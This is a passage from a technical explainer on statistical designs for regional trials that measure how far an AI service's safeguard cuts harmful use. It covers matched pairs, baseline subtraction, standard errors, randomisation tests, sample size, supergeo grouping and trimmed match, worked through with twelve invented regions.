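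Imai, King and Nall (2009) show in *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments* that this bias disappears if the two regions in each pair have the same number of users, or if the effect per user is the same in both. They propose weighting each pair by its total number of users, as in this example. A more common method gives less weight to pairs whose regions differ in size. It would give the pair above three quarters of the weight of a pair with 200,000 users in each region.

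These weights lower the variance, but they also move the estimate towards the safeguard's effect in well-matched pairs. Imai and colleagues warn against using them when effects differ between pairs, because the resulting bias can be arbitrarily large. Ordinary regression software applies these weights automatically if an analyst includes a separate intercept for each pair, so a company can down-weight its worst-matched pairs without intending to.

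Software can also change which average the analyst estimates. *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (Bugni, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an effect that weights all regions equally from one that weights them by size, which correspond to the 26.7% and 19.1% in the invented example. For estimating the effect across all individuals, *Model-assisted analyses of cluster-randomized experiments* (2021) recommends a regression on regional totals, adjusted for region size and other characteristics.

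*Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) presents software that tests whether results depend on group size. With six pairs, such a test would miss all but the largest differences, so a company should choose in advance which average to estimate, rather than rely on the test to show that the choice doesn't matter.

### Subtracting each region's baseline

Region A had 1,000 more incidents than region B before the trial began, and the company knows this. It can therefore compare changes since the baseline period instead of raw counts:

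R̂ = 2 × Σₖ [(Cₖ − Cₖ⁰) − (Tₖ − Tₖ⁰)] / B

Cₖ⁰ and Tₖ⁰ are the same two regions' counts in the baseline period. These were fixed before the lottery, and each region was equally likely to be treated, so subtracting the baseline counts doesn't change the average of the estimate.

Suppose every region's count would have stayed at its baseline level without the safeguard. The control regions then show no change, and the count in each treated region falls by exactly the number of incidents prevented. The standard deviation drops from 14.8 points to 0.8. Most of the remaining variation arises because the safeguard prevents 400 incidents in A and only 300 in B.

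Real counts are less steady. Suppose each region's level also drifts independently between the two periods, with a standard deviation of 10% of its baseline, and the safeguard still prevents the same number of incidents. The standard deviation of the estimate is 8.4 points, compared with 17.0 without the subtraction. Regions A and B cause 86% of the remaining variance. A 10% change in A is 400 incidents, as many as region I has in a month.

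Random variation in the two periods' incident counts adds a little more error. If incidents occur independently, this variation has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so even with no drift the estimate would be off by about 2.6 points rather than 0.8. A longer baseline period, with its counts scaled to the length of the trial, would reduce the part of this error that comes from the baseline.

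Subtracting a fixed share of the baseline, such as 80%, is sometimes better than subtracting all of it. Regions C and D, for example, differ by only 20 incidents, so subtracting their whole baselines removes a small gap and adds the noise of two more counts. *General forms of finite population central limit theorems* (2016) cites a proof by Middleton and Aronow that this kind of adjustment stays unbiased if the share is set in advance. A company could choose the share that would have worked best in earlier months.

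Analysts can instead estimate the adjustment from the trial itself, and avoid bias by leaving out one pair at a time. To adjust pair A–B, they fit a model to the other five pairs and use it to predict how far A and B would differ. Mann and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased even if the model is wrong, because the prediction doesn't depend on which region of that pair was drawn. In this trial, the method would help least with pair A–B, where adjustment matters most, because the model would have to predict A from regions no more than a quarter of its size.

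Vaver and Koehler use a regression to account for both size and growth. They model each region's count in the test period as the sum of a constant, a multiple of its earlier count and the effect of the extra advertising, and they give larger regions less weight per incident because their counts vary more. Chen and Au (2019), in *Robust Causal Inference for Incremental Return on Ad Spend*, object that the result can be quite sensitive to the choice of weights.

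A comparison of growth rates is simpler. Analysts divide the treated regions' total by its baseline, do the same for the control regions, and see how much lower the treated ratio is:

R̂ = 1 − (ΣTₖ / ΣTₖ⁰) / (ΣCₖ / ΣCₖ⁰)

In the steady version of the example, this estimate averages 19.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The small bias is worth accepting because the result stays the same if incidents grow by 25% everywhere.

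### Standard errors

The standard deviations above use both potential outcomes of every region. A company sees only one of them, so it cannot calculate the true variance of its estimate. Imai and colleagues show how to estimate an upper bound from the spread between pairs. If Dₖ is twice the difference for pair k, with or without the baseline subtracted, D̄ is the average of these numbers and m is the number of pairs, the standard error is

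SE = (1/B) × √{ [m / (m − 1)] × Σₖ (Dₖ − D̄)² }

The squared standard error is too large on average unless the safeguard prevents the same number of incidents in every pair. The formula counts all differences between pairs as noise, including those that arise because one pair is larger or responds better. In the steady example with baselines subtracted, the standard error is around 4 points, about five times the true standard deviation of 0.8.

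With few pairs, Imai and colleagues multiply the standard error by a value from the t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval with six pairs, that value is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96. The method assumes that the pair differences are roughly normally distributed, which is implausible when one pair has more than half of all incidents.

Using 1.96 as the critical value with few pairs makes confidence intervals too narrow. Bai, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs*, simulated trials with 12 pairs and no true effect. Their 95% intervals contained the true value only 90% to 92% of the time. When effects varied and the largest groups were almost ten times the size of the smallest, coverage fell to 88.5%.

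A more common mistake in a paired trial is to cluster standard errors by region when the data have one row per user or per day. Clustering by region accounts for the dependence between rows from the same region, but the two regions in a pair aren't independent either, since one has the safeguard only if the other doesn't.

de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2019), in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, proved that if the regression has a separate intercept for each pair and all regions have the same number of rows, clustering by region gives exactly half the variance that clustering by pair does. With many pairs and an equal effect in each, a test at the 5% level then gives a false positive 16.5% of the time. Of the nine published paired experiments they surveyed, eight clustered by the unit of randomisation and none by pair. They reran 372 regressions from these experiments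 with clustering by pair, and the number of significant results fell from 162 to 109.

### A test based on the draw

The randomisation test, the lottery-based test mentioned earlier, starts from the hypothesis that the safeguard did not change the count in any region. If that is true, swapping treatment and control in a pair would only change the sign of the pair's difference, so analysts can calculate what the estimate would have been under every other possible draw. The test does not require a standard error or a normal distribution.

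With six pairs, the two-sided p-value reaches its minimum of 3.1% only if all six differences have the same sign.

The table applies both methods to the two opposite draws mentioned above, assuming that levels stay steady.

| Treated regions (invented) | Data used | Estimate | 95% t interval | Randomisation p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, C, E, G, I, K | Trial counts only | 3.7% | −28% to 35% | 81% |
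| B, D, F, H, J, L | Trial counts only | 34.5% | −11% to 80% | 3.1% |
| A, C, E, G, I, K | Baseline subtracted | 20.0% | 8% to 32% | 3.1% |
| B, D, F, H, J, L | Baseline subtracted | 18.2% | 9% to 28% | 3.1% |

With trial counts only, the same safeguard looks useless in one draw and very effective in the other. Only the second result is significant, so a company that published only significant results would report a 34.5% reduction, nearly twice the true one. Subtracting the baseline gives a significant reduction close to 19.1% in both draws.

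A low p-value is evidence that the safeguard changed harmful use in at least one region, but this doesn't imply that it reduced harmful use overall. For example, a filter could prevent 100 incidents in one region and cause 100 in another by provoking users there. The hypothesis of no change in any region would then be false, even though the overall reduction would be zero.

Bai and colleagues prove that their version of the test is exact for the strict hypothesis that the safeguard leaves the whole distribution of outcomes unchanged. The test is reliable for the hypothesis that the average effect is zero only if there are many pairs and analysts divide the estimate by a suitable standard error before comparing draws. They still recommend the test for trials with fewer than 50 pairs, because in their simulations it kept the false positive rate closer to 5% than the alternatives did.

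The same test can produce an interval for the size of the reduction. Analysts suppose that the safeguard cuts harmful use by the same percentage in every region, undo that cut by dividing the treated counts by the fraction that would remain (0.8 for a 20% cut), and run the test again. The interval contains every percentage that the test does not reject. With six pairs, the test rejects a percentage only if all six differences have the same sign after this adjustment, so the interval runs from the smallest cut found in any pair to the largest. In the steady example with baselines subtracted, that is 10% to 30%. The cut is not equal across regions in this example, as the method assumes, but the interval still contains the overall reduction.

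### How many pairs a trial needs

Before the launch, the company should work out whether the trial is large enough to detect a reduction worth knowing about. Medical researchers often use a formula that Hayes and Bennett published in 1999. For matched pairs, the number needed is

c = 2 + (z₁ + z₂)² × [(λ₀ + λ₁)/y + k²(λ₀² + λ₁²)] / (λ₀ − λ₁)²

The rates of harmful use without and with the safeguard are λ₀ and λ₁, and y is the amount of use in each region, measured in user-months (one person using the service for one month). The within-pair variation, k, is the standard deviation of the true rates without the safeguard in regions of the same pair, divided by the mean of those rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction of the assumed size, z₂ is 0.84. The extra 2 is there because the variation has to be estimated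 from a small number of pairs.

Suppose the company wants to detect a fall from 20 to 15 incidents per 100,000 user-months, with a within-pair variation of 0.15 and 100,000 user-months in each region. The first term in the square brackets is 20 + 15 = 35, and the second is 0.0225 × (400 + 225) = 14.1. Dividing their sum, 49.1, by 5² and multiplying by 7.85 gives 15.4. Adding 2 gives 17.4, so the trial needs 18 pairs.

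With a million user-months in each region, the first term shrinks to 3.5 and the second stays the same, so the trial needs only 8 pairs. The table shows the number of pairs needed for other values.

| Within-pair variation | 100,000 user-months per region | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 18 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 26 | 16 | 15 |

The randomisation test needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level, so the 3 and 4 pairs in the top row are too few for a company that plans to use it.

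Smaller reductions take many more pairs to detect. With a million user-months per region and a variation of 0.15, the company would need 8 pairs to detect a fall from 20 to 15 incidents per 100,000 user-months, but 42 pairs to detect a fall from 20 to 18. False flags also increase the number of pairs needed. If the classifier adds 5 false flags per 100,000 user-months everywhere, the measured rate falls from 25 to 20 rather than from 20 to 15, and the trial needs 11 pairs instead of 8 (assuming the flags vary within pairs as much as the incidents do).

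### Why more users eventually stop helping

Adding users reduces only the randomness of the counts. In a region with 100,000 user-months and a rate of 20, the count would typically be about 4.5 incidents, or 22%, above or below its expected value. With 10 million user-months, chance variation is only about 2%. But if the region's true rate is 15% higher than its partner's, it stays 15% higher however many people use the service. In the example with a variation of 0.15, the trial would need at least 7 pairs even with an unlimited number of users.

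Imai and colleagues found the same limit in planning calculations based on their trial of health insurance in Mexico. Beyond about 50 households per area, surveying more households barely reduced the smallest effect they could detect, while adding pairs of areas kept reducing it. They caution that a new area can cost much more than extra households in an existing one. An AI company collects counts automatically, so its main constraint is that a country has a limited number of regions with borders that few users cross.

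Martin and colleagues argued in 1993 that with fewer than about ten pairs, a paired trial is probably less likely to detect an effect than an unpaired one, because the analysis has fewer degrees of freedom. Imai and colleagues reply that this calculation assumes regions of equal size. They found that when sizes differ and analysts match on them, pairing was better for nearly all the outcomes in the Mexican data, even with as few as three pairs. Regions of an AI service usually differ a great deal in size, so the reply from Imai and colleagues seems the better guide here.

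Analysts can estimate the within-pair variation from past data, but they should remove the part caused by chance in the counts, since the formula already includes it. If they plan to subtract baselines, they should estimate how much the change in rates between periods differs between the two regions, because a constant difference cancels out.

The dry run on past data described earlier avoids most of these approximations. Vaver and Koehler split the data into a mock baseline and a mock test period of the planned lengths. Their method predicted the interval widths of one real advertising trial quite accurately after the first few days. When the planned trial was too long for the available data, the simulation had to reuse days and overestimated the precision. A company planning a two-month trial with a two-month baseline should therefore have at least four months of earlier counts.

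Simulation is the only sensible choice for the twelve invented regions, because the Hayes and Bennett formula assumes regions of similar size, which these are not. With baselines subtracted and a 10% drift, the standard deviation of the estimate is 8.4 points. Even if the company knew that figure exactly and the errors were normally distributed, it would detect the true reduction of 19.1% only about 62% of the time. Having ten times as many users in every region would not improve that chance, because the drift would also grow tenfold, from 400 incidents to 4,000 in region A.

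## Grouping regions that have no good match

In the invented example, region A has 4,000 incidents a month and no other single region is similar, but regions B, G and H have 4,010 in total. If the company tosses a coin to decide whether A or the other three get the safeguard first, the two sides start with almost the same number of incidents, and every region stays in the trial.

*Supergeo Design* (Chen et al., 2023) turned this idea into a general method for advertising trials. A "supergeo" is several regions added together and treated as one. A matched pair is the special case in which each supergeo contains one region.

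### Scoring sets of regions and choosing among them

The method starts by scoring every small set of regions. For each set, a computer tries all the ways of splitting it into two sides, adds up the baseline incidents on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest gap. The score of set S is that gap squared:

score(S) = min [Z(S₊) − Z(S₋)]²

S₊ and S₋ are the two sides, and Z is the number of baseline incidents on a side. There are seven ways to split A, B, G and H into two sides. Putting A and H against B and G leaves a gap of 990 incidents. Putting A against the other three leaves a gap of 10, so the score is 10² = 100. Chen and colleagues square the gap because the variance of the estimate depends on squared gaps.

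The computer then picks the sets with the lowest total score that together cover every region exactly once. This is an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers:

minimise Σ score(S) × x_S, adding over all candidate sets S

so that, for every region, the x_S of the sets containing it add up to 1

and Σ x_S ≥ κ, where each x_S is 0 or 1

Here x_S is 1 if the design uses set S and 0 otherwise, and κ is the smallest number of sets the analysts will accept. A separate coin toss for each chosen set decides which side gets the safeguard first.

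With two to four regions per set, the twelve invented regions have 781 candidate sets. If the company requires at least five sets, the lowest possible total is 650. One design with this total compares A with B, G and H and keeps the pairs C–D, E–F, I–J and K–L. (One other design ties with it.) The table compares this design with six pairs and with two designs that use fewer, larger sets. The standard deviations are for the crude estimate without baselines subtracted, and assume that levels do not change.

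| Design (invented) | Sets | Total score | Possible draws | Smallest two-sided p-value | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Six pairs | 6 | 1,000,650 | 64 | 3.1% | 14.8 points |
| A against B, G and H, plus four pairs | 5 | 650 | 32 | 6.3% | 1.5 points |
| Three sets of four | 3 | 200 | 8 | 25% | 1.4 points |
| All twelve regions in one set | 1 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 1.6 points |

In all four designs, the estimate averages 19.1%, the true overall reduction. Grouping B, G and H cuts the standard deviation to about a tenth of its previous size, and larger sets barely reduce it further. The twelve regions can be split into two sides with exactly 6,435 incidents each, but the estimate still varies by 1.6 points because the safeguard prevents 200 more incidents on one side than on the other.

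Grouping also reduces the number of possible draws. In all 32 draws of the five-set design, the treated side of every set has fewer incidents than the control side, so the p-value is always 6.3% and the randomisation test can never detect the safeguard's effect at the 5% level. Twelve regions can form six sets only if every set is a pair, so any grouping causes this problem. Thirteen regions would allow six sets, made up of five pairs and a set of three.

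A t interval from five sets can exclude zero. If A, C, E, I and K get the safeguard first, the estimate is 17.2% and the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 30%. But such an interval is doubtful when one set has 62% of all incidents.

The company could also have kept its six pairs and subtracted each region's baseline. In the steady example, that gives a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which is lower than with grouping. If each region's level drifts by 10%, the two methods are nearly equal, at 8.4 points for pairs with baselines subtracted and 8.5 for the grouped design, because grouping doesn't reduce A's own fluctuations. Grouping does better if all regions grow together. With 25% growth everywhere, its standard deviation is 1.8 points, against 2.9 for pairs with baselines subtracted, though comparing growth rates would fix this for the pairs too. In this example, grouping mostly does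 at the planning stage what a good analysis could do afterwards. It is more useful to a company that wants to report a plain difference in counts or doubts its baseline adjustment.

### Why the search is hard

A computer can find the best pairs quickly, even with hundreds of regions. If sets can contain three regions, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also give fast methods for many well-known problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

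Chen and colleagues prove this using a puzzle known to be NP-hard. The task is to decide whether all the numbers in three equally long lists can be grouped into triples, each with one number from each list, that add up to a given target. The proof turns every number into the size of a region. If the target is 10, a 2 from the first list becomes 102, a 3 from the second becomes 303, and a 5 from the third becomes 405, which is 400 plus the target minus 5. The regions of 102 and 303 balance the region of 405 exactly because 2, 3 and 5 add up to 10. Three regions can balance only if they come from different lists, because 1 + 3 = 4 is the only way to balance the added hundreds. A fast method that could always tell whether regions form perfectly balanced threes would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

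NP-hardness is a statement about the worst cases, and moderate problems are manageable. With about 50 regions and up to four per set, standard software solved the integer programme in under an hour. But the 210 US market areas have about 80 million candidate sets, and Chen and colleagues estimate that solving that problem directly could take weeks. They use two shortcuts to reduce the number of candidates:

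- The partition shortcut randomly divides the regions into several parts and considers only sets whose regions all come from the same part. It misses every set that crosses parts, but analysts can run it many times in parallel with different random divisions.
- The per-region shortcut concentrates on the largest regions, which are the hardest to match. For each of them, it keeps only the best-scoring fraction of the sets that contain it. Small regions that already match well stay in pairs, which keeps the number of sets high.

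Analysts run both with various settings and keep the design with the lowest total score. This takes a few hours on one machine, which is fast enough for a trial that will last weeks. The resulting design is good, though not necessarily the best one.

### Tests with equal effects

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two real advertising datasets, each covering the 210 market areas. They formed pairs and groups from four weeks of data, then added an artificial advertising effect to the next four weeks. In the tests with equal effects, each extra dollar of advertising had a return of 1 in every area. They repeated the draw 10,000 times and calculated the root-mean-square error.

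With matched pairs, the error was 0.97 on one dataset and 2.03 on the other, so a typical estimate was off by about the true return on the first and about twice that on the second. Grouping areas into sets of at most four reduced the error to 0.42 and 0.30. Leaving out badly matched pairs did about as well overall, with errors of 0.33 and 0.42, but it excluded some areas and, when effects were unequal, introduced a bias that grouping avoided.

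The fall from 2.03 to 0.30 probably overstates how much grouping would improve a well-analysed trial. The estimate used raw totals from the test weeks without subtracting each area's baseline, so the results for the pairs reflected differences in size that a company could partly remove.

### How large the sets should be

Raising the maximum size never raises the total score, because the computer has more sets to choose from. The larger choice also includes more sets that balance only by chance. In the invented example, A on one side and B, G and H on the other differ by 10 incidents in the baseline month. Even if nothing changes, and even if incidents occur independently, chance will typically move that gap by about 90 incidents in any given month. The difference between a total score of 650 and one of 200 is therefore meaningless. Chen and colleagues call this problem overfitting to the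 baseline period and suggest using held-back data to choose the maximum size.

They measured the problem in a simulated market of 40 regions. As they raised the maximum group size from two to eight regions, the gaps in the baseline data kept shrinking, but the gaps in the test data stopped shrinking at four. The table gives the simple estimate's errors and how often an interval meant to contain the true value 80% of the time did so.

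| Largest set allowed | Sets | Root-mean-square error | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 20 | 0.554 | 76% |
| 3 | 14 | 0.163 | 85% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.100 | 76% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.104 | 76% |
| 6 | 7 | 0.165 | 75% |
| 7 | 6 | 0.105 | 78% |
| 8 | 5 | 0.113 | 69% |

Allowing sets of three produced most of the gain, and allowing sets larger than four produced no further gain. When Chen and colleagues also trimmed badly matched sets, the error was lowest with sets of up to three, at 0.059, and coverage ranged from 62% to 76%. Only one of the fourteen combinations of set size and estimate reached the intended 80% coverage. Coverage was also too low with plain pairs, so grouping does not fully explain the shortfall. A company that reports such an interval for a handful of sets is probably overstating its certainty. The results also come from a single simulated market, which may be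 why the error rises sharply at a maximum set size of six and falls again at seven.

Another reason to prefer many small sets is that they are harder to attack. Suppose a critic sees the sets before the draw and claims that regions differ in some hidden way that the baseline counts don't show. Chen and colleagues model this by letting the critic change the underlying number of incidents in every region by up to a share η. The most damaging choice is to raise the larger side of each set and lower the smaller one, so that a set's gap becomes

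|Z(S₊) − Z(S₋)| + η × [Z(S₊) + Z(S₋)]

The estimate is still unbiased because the coin tosses come after the grouping, but its variance grows with the square of each set's size. In the simulated market, with η at 5%, the error fell from 0.79 with pairs to 0.39 with sets of up to four, then rose to 0.50 with sets of up to eight. The invented regions show the same pattern. If the safeguard has no effect and the critic can change each region by 5%, six pairs give a typical error of 21.1% of all incidents, compared with 6.8% for the five-set design, 7.1% for three sets of four and 10% for a single set.

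The argument builds on *A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues, 2020), which models an experimenter weighing expected precision against guarantees that hold in bad cases. It finds that randomising is optimal when the sample is large and robustness matters. In the summary given in *Balancing covariates in randomized experiments with the Gram–Schmidt Walk design* (Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues, 2019), an experimenter with nobody else to persuade would pick the most balanced assignment, and randomises to convince a sceptical audience. A company testing its own safeguard has to convince regulators and campaigners. If it put all twelve regions in one set, a critic could explain away the result with a single difference between the two sides, such as a police campaign in A. The five-set design only partly solves this problem, because a single coin toss still determines the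 assignment for 62% of incidents.

Harshaw and colleagues also offer a design with no fixed groups. Each unit has an even chance of treatment, but the assignments depend on one another so that measured characteristics are similar in both arms. The experimenter uses one setting to choose how much randomness to give up for that balance.

### Later variants

*Optimized Supergeo Design* (Shaw, 2025) tries to make the search much faster. The method first condenses each region's characteristics, such as population, income and past revenue, into a few numbers and clusters similar regions. An integer programme then assigns whole clusters to treatment or control so that the two arms have similar averages. Analysts can give extra weight to characteristics that may change how well the treatment works.

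Computing the design takes 0.22 seconds for 210 regions, which Shaw describes as over five million times faster than exact methods that take weeks. It is roughly 50,000 times faster than the shortcuts of Chen and colleagues, which take hours, but few companies need a trial design within a second.

The method does not improve accuracy either. In 50 simulated datasets of 200 regions, its error was 7% higher than that of randomly assigning individual regions, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.68). Shaw says the method only matches randomisation, and that its value is operational because advertisers may find it easier to buy media for large blocks. That does not help a company that can switch a safeguard on region by region. A second way of clustering, which used a network of related regions, had an error more than four times that of randomisation. Shaw attributes this to clusters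 so uniform (all high-income or all low-income, for example) that about 20 of them could not form two balanced arms.

Another of Shaw's simulations shows a large advantage, with an error of 0.024 against 0.066 for the original grouping method. But in that simulation the original method, which is meant to improve balance, produced groups almost five times less balanced than ordinary pairs, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the method performs when it works as intended. Shaw describes only the results to expect from the main test with unequal effects. The programme also assigns the treatment to clusters itself, so a company that wanted a randomisation test would have to add its own lottery.

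PANGEO, the mlsynth tool that matches regions whose counts rise and fall together, can also group them. It scores each group by how much the gap between its two sides varies over time, using the first 70% of the baseline period, and keeps the remaining 30% to estimate the noise. It then tries different maximum group sizes and picks the one that should allow the trial to detect the smallest effect, so the choice isn't based on how well the groups fit the data used to form them.

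There is little evidence for PANGEO's groups. mlsynth's *Replications* lists a simulation by the package's own developers as the check on the tool. That simulation, which produced the 30-fold gain in precision, allowed only one region per side, so it tested matching on time paths but not grouping. In other simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 93% of the time when the gap between sides was stable, 87% with trends and seasons, and 60% when the regions' common influences drifted without returning to a fixed level. Misuse of AI may be closer to the last case.

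PANGEO also averages the regions on each side, whereas Chen and colleagues add them up. B, G and H average 1,337 incidents, a third of A's number, so a 10% rise everywhere would add 400 incidents to A's side and 134 to the other side's average. To estimate the overall reduction, analysts should enter incidents per user into PANGEO and weight regions by their number of users.

Google's current toolkit does not combine poorly matched regions into groups. *Meridian GeoX* (Jiao, Li and Sinn, 2026) presents it as an open-source framework for regional trials. According to Google's *Design methodology*, the toolkit by default sorts regions into four clusters by volume, trend and seasonality, and randomises within each cluster. Google's *Configure your preferred design* describes an option to exclude regions, usually large metropolitan areas where a trial might disrupt too much advertising.

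### When regions can be added together

Adding regions together makes sense for sales because a dollar counts the same wherever a customer spends it. Chen and colleagues note that this does not hold in every field. In medicine, for example, matching two patients with a group of three may be meaningless. Harmful incidents are closer to sales, provided analysts add up counts of the same kind of harm. A total of 200 scam attempts in G and H can stand in for 200 in A. But if the incidents in G and H are insults and those in A are requests for help with fraud, the totals may match in the baseline month and then change for unrelated reasons.

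The counts must also be comparable across regions. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of incidents in most languages but only 40% in the language of A and B. It then flags 1,600 incidents in A, 1,200 in B and 400 in H, so A appears to match B and H combined exactly. But A actually has 4,000 incidents, while B and H together have 3,500. Analysts should use human labels to correct the counts before they form groups, since a group can combine languages with different error rates.

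The method of Chen and colleagues does not account for distance or travel between regions, and they list both as future work. If many people commute between A and G, putting the two on opposite sides could cause spillover. A company could remove such sets from the list of candidates before running the programme. Chen and colleagues also propose forming sets with three or four sides and treating only one, because advertising is expensive. A company testing a safeguard would want to protect two sides of a three-sided set and leave one as the control.

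Grouped regions also have to stay in the same arm throughout the trial. If B, G and H were controls and a new law required the safeguard in G halfway through, only B and H would remain to compare with A. Their combined 3,500 incidents would no longer match A's total.

Finally, grouping can hide unequal effects. The safeguard cuts harmful use by 10% in A and by 15% in B, G and H combined, because G and H respond better than B. The estimate for the whole service is still unbiased, but the average cut across the set is 12.5%, which is neither the effect among the practised users of A and B nor the effect among the users of G and H. A company that wants to know how the safeguard works among practised users has to compare A with B, even if that comparison is noisy.

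## How poorly matched pairs are trimmed and what that gains

Trimming gains precision by leaving out some regions, whereas grouping keeps them all in the trial. Analysts can trim before the lottery, using baseline data to decide which regions enter it, or after the trial, by dropping pairs whose results show that the two regions were a poor match. Either kind of trimming can bias the estimate when the safeguard's effect differs between regions. To show the gain in precision without that bias, the examples below now assume that the invented service's safeguard cuts harmful use by 20% in all twelve regions.

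### Trimming before the draw

Pairing all the regions and then discarding the worst pair can miss better pairs. Suppose four regions have 100, 190, 200 and 290 incidents. The best way to pair all four is 100 with 190 and 200 with 290, which gives each pair a gap of 90. Discarding either pair still leaves a gap of 90, whereas pairing 190 with 200 and discarding the other two regions leaves a gap of only 10.

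In *Trimmed Match Design*, Chen and colleagues find the best subset of pairs by adding dummy regions, a method they credit to earlier work by Lu and others. To form n pairs from N regions, the analyst adds N − 2n dummies. Each dummy is at distance zero from every real region and at infinite distance from every other dummy. An infinite distance forbids a pair, as Lu, Greevy and colleagues (2011) explain in *Optimal Nonbipartite Matching and Its Statistical Applications*, so the ordinary matching algorithm pairs each dummy with a real region. It chooses the real regions that would otherwise add most to the total distance. The analyst then discards every pair that contains a dummy.

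To get five pairs from the twelve invented regions, the company adds two dummy regions. The algorithm pairs them with A and B, which are then dropped. This reduces the sum of the gaps within pairs from 1,050 incidents to 50. Suppose the company estimates the reduction in incidents by subtracting the treated regions' total from the control regions' total, then dividing by the treated regions' baseline incidents. If incident levels otherwise stay steady, the typical error falls from about 16 percentage points with six pairs to 0.9 with five.

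Trimming further would not help. Leaving out C and D as well would reduce the sum of the gaps to 30, but the trial would have fewer incidents to count. Including chance variation in the counts, the typical error would rise from about 2.6 points with five pairs to about 3.1 with four.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated markets of 100 regions, in which a few regions were much larger than the rest. Trimming from 50 pairs to 45 cut the root-mean-square error by nearly half, and the error kept falling as they removed more pairs. The removed regions tended to be the large ones. In one worked example, an advertiser who wanted to spend no more than 2% of sales would do best with 24 pairs, which leaves out more than half of the regions.

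Trimming would help a safeguard study less than it helped the simulated advertising study. The simulated advertiser had a fixed budget, so with fewer pairs it spent more in each remaining region, which made the effect there easier to detect. A company can't make a filter stronger in some regions by leaving it off in others. If the ten trimmed regions were the ten largest, they had about 36% of the market, and going from 50 pairs to 45 with the strength of the treatment held constant would reduce the error by only about a fifth.

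Real trials also leave out many regions. The advertising trial that Chen and colleagues describe used around 60 pairs from a little over 200 market areas, so roughly 40% of the areas took no part. Budget and other marketing limits influenced the number of pairs. The 80% confidence interval after the trial was about as wide as predicted at the design stage.

Chen and colleagues point out in *Supergeo Design* that excluding a region may mean an advertiser stops advertising there and loses sales. In a safeguard trial, exclusion can benefit the region, because the company can switch the safeguard on there immediately instead of waiting for the draw.

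### Turning advertising spend into a safeguard's dose

Trimming after the trial uses Trimmed Match, a method Chen and Au developed to estimate extra sales per extra dollar of advertising. For each pair, it requires the difference in sales and the difference in spending between the treated and control regions.

A safeguard has no spending, but the treated region's baseline incidents, scaled to the length of the trial, can serve as its dose. This is the most natural choice because these are roughly the incidents the safeguard could prevent. The control region's dose is zero. The effect per unit of dose is then the share of baseline incidents prevented, which is the percentage cut in incidents if levels would have stayed steady without the safeguard.

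A company could instead use the number of requests the safeguard screened as the dose. The effect would then be incidents prevented per screened request, and equal effects would mean that this rate is the same in every region. That is implausible if harmful requests are more common in some regions than in others, so baseline incidents are usually the better dose.

### Trimming after the results are in

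For any candidate cut θ, analysts calculate a residual for each pair:

eₖ(θ) = (Cₖ − Tₖ) − θXₖ

Cₖ and Tₖ are the control and treated counts during the trial, and Xₖ is the dose in the treated region. The residual is the part of the difference between the two counts that a cut of θ doesn't explain. Analysts sort the residuals, drop the same number from the top and the bottom, and average the rest. The estimate is the θ that makes this average zero.

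Suppose the lottery gives the safeguard to A, C, F, H, I and L, and the analysts drop one pair at each end. The table shows the residuals for three candidate cuts.

| Pair (invented) | Treated region | Control minus treated | Dose | Residual at 10% | Residual at 30% | Residual at 19.5% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A–B | A | −200 | 4,000 | −600 | −1,400 | −981 |
| C–D | C | 180 | 1,000 | 80 | −120 | −15 |
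| E–F | F | 168 | 790 | 89 | −69 | 14 |
| G–H | H | 110 | 500 | 60 | −40 | 12 |
| I–J | I | 75 | 400 | 35 | −45 | −3 |
| K–L | L | 54 | 245 | 29.5 | −19.5 | 6 |
| Average of the four kept | | | | 51.1 | −68.5 | 0 |

At 10%, the method drops A–B and E–F, and the other four residuals average 51.1, so 10% is too low. At 30%, it drops A–B and K–L, and the average is negative, so 30% is too high. The average reaches zero at 19.5%, so that is the estimate, close to the true 20%. Without trimming, it would be 5.6%. Over all possible draws, the typical error is about 1.1 points with trimming and 16 without. The error with trimming is slightly larger than if A and B were removed before the draw, because the method also has to drop a good pair from the opposite end.

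Once analysts know which pairs stay in, the estimate is the total difference in those pairs divided by their total dose. They have to search for those pairs because the order of the residuals changes with θ. In advertising, the search can produce several answers, and Chen and Au then choose the one whose residuals are most symmetric around zero. With a safeguard that is off in every control region, there is only one answer. Every dose is positive, so every residual falls as θ rises, and the average of those kept crosses zero only once.

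Analysts should trim on the residuals, which have the safeguard's effect removed, rather than on the raw differences between control and treated counts. A large pair can have a big raw difference just because the safeguard prevented many incidents there, even if the two regions match perfectly. Chen and Au warn that the raw differences need not be symmetric around zero, so dropping the extremes can distort the result.

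### Why equal effects make trimming safe

The method assumes that there is no spillover and that the effect per unit of dose is the same in every region.

Under both assumptions, the treated count is the number of incidents there would have been without the safeguard, minus θ times the dose. At the true θ, the effect therefore cancels out of the residual:

eₖ(θ) = Aₖ × [Yₖ₁(0) − Yₖ₂(0)]

Here Yₖ₁(0) and Yₖ₂(0) are the numbers of incidents the two regions of pair k would have without the safeguard. Aₖ is 1 if the lottery picks the second region for treatment and −1 if it picks the first. The gap in brackets is fixed before the lottery, which only decides its sign. For pair A–B, the residual at the true cut of 20% is either −1,000 or 1,000, with equal probability.

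If every coin toss had gone the other way, all the residuals would change sign. The largest would become the smallest, so the method would drop the same pairs, and the average of the rest would be the same size with the opposite sign. At the true θ, the trimmed average is therefore as likely to be above zero as below it by any given amount, however badly some pairs match. This argument fails if effects are unequal, because the residuals then also contain differences in effect, which a coin toss does not balance around zero.

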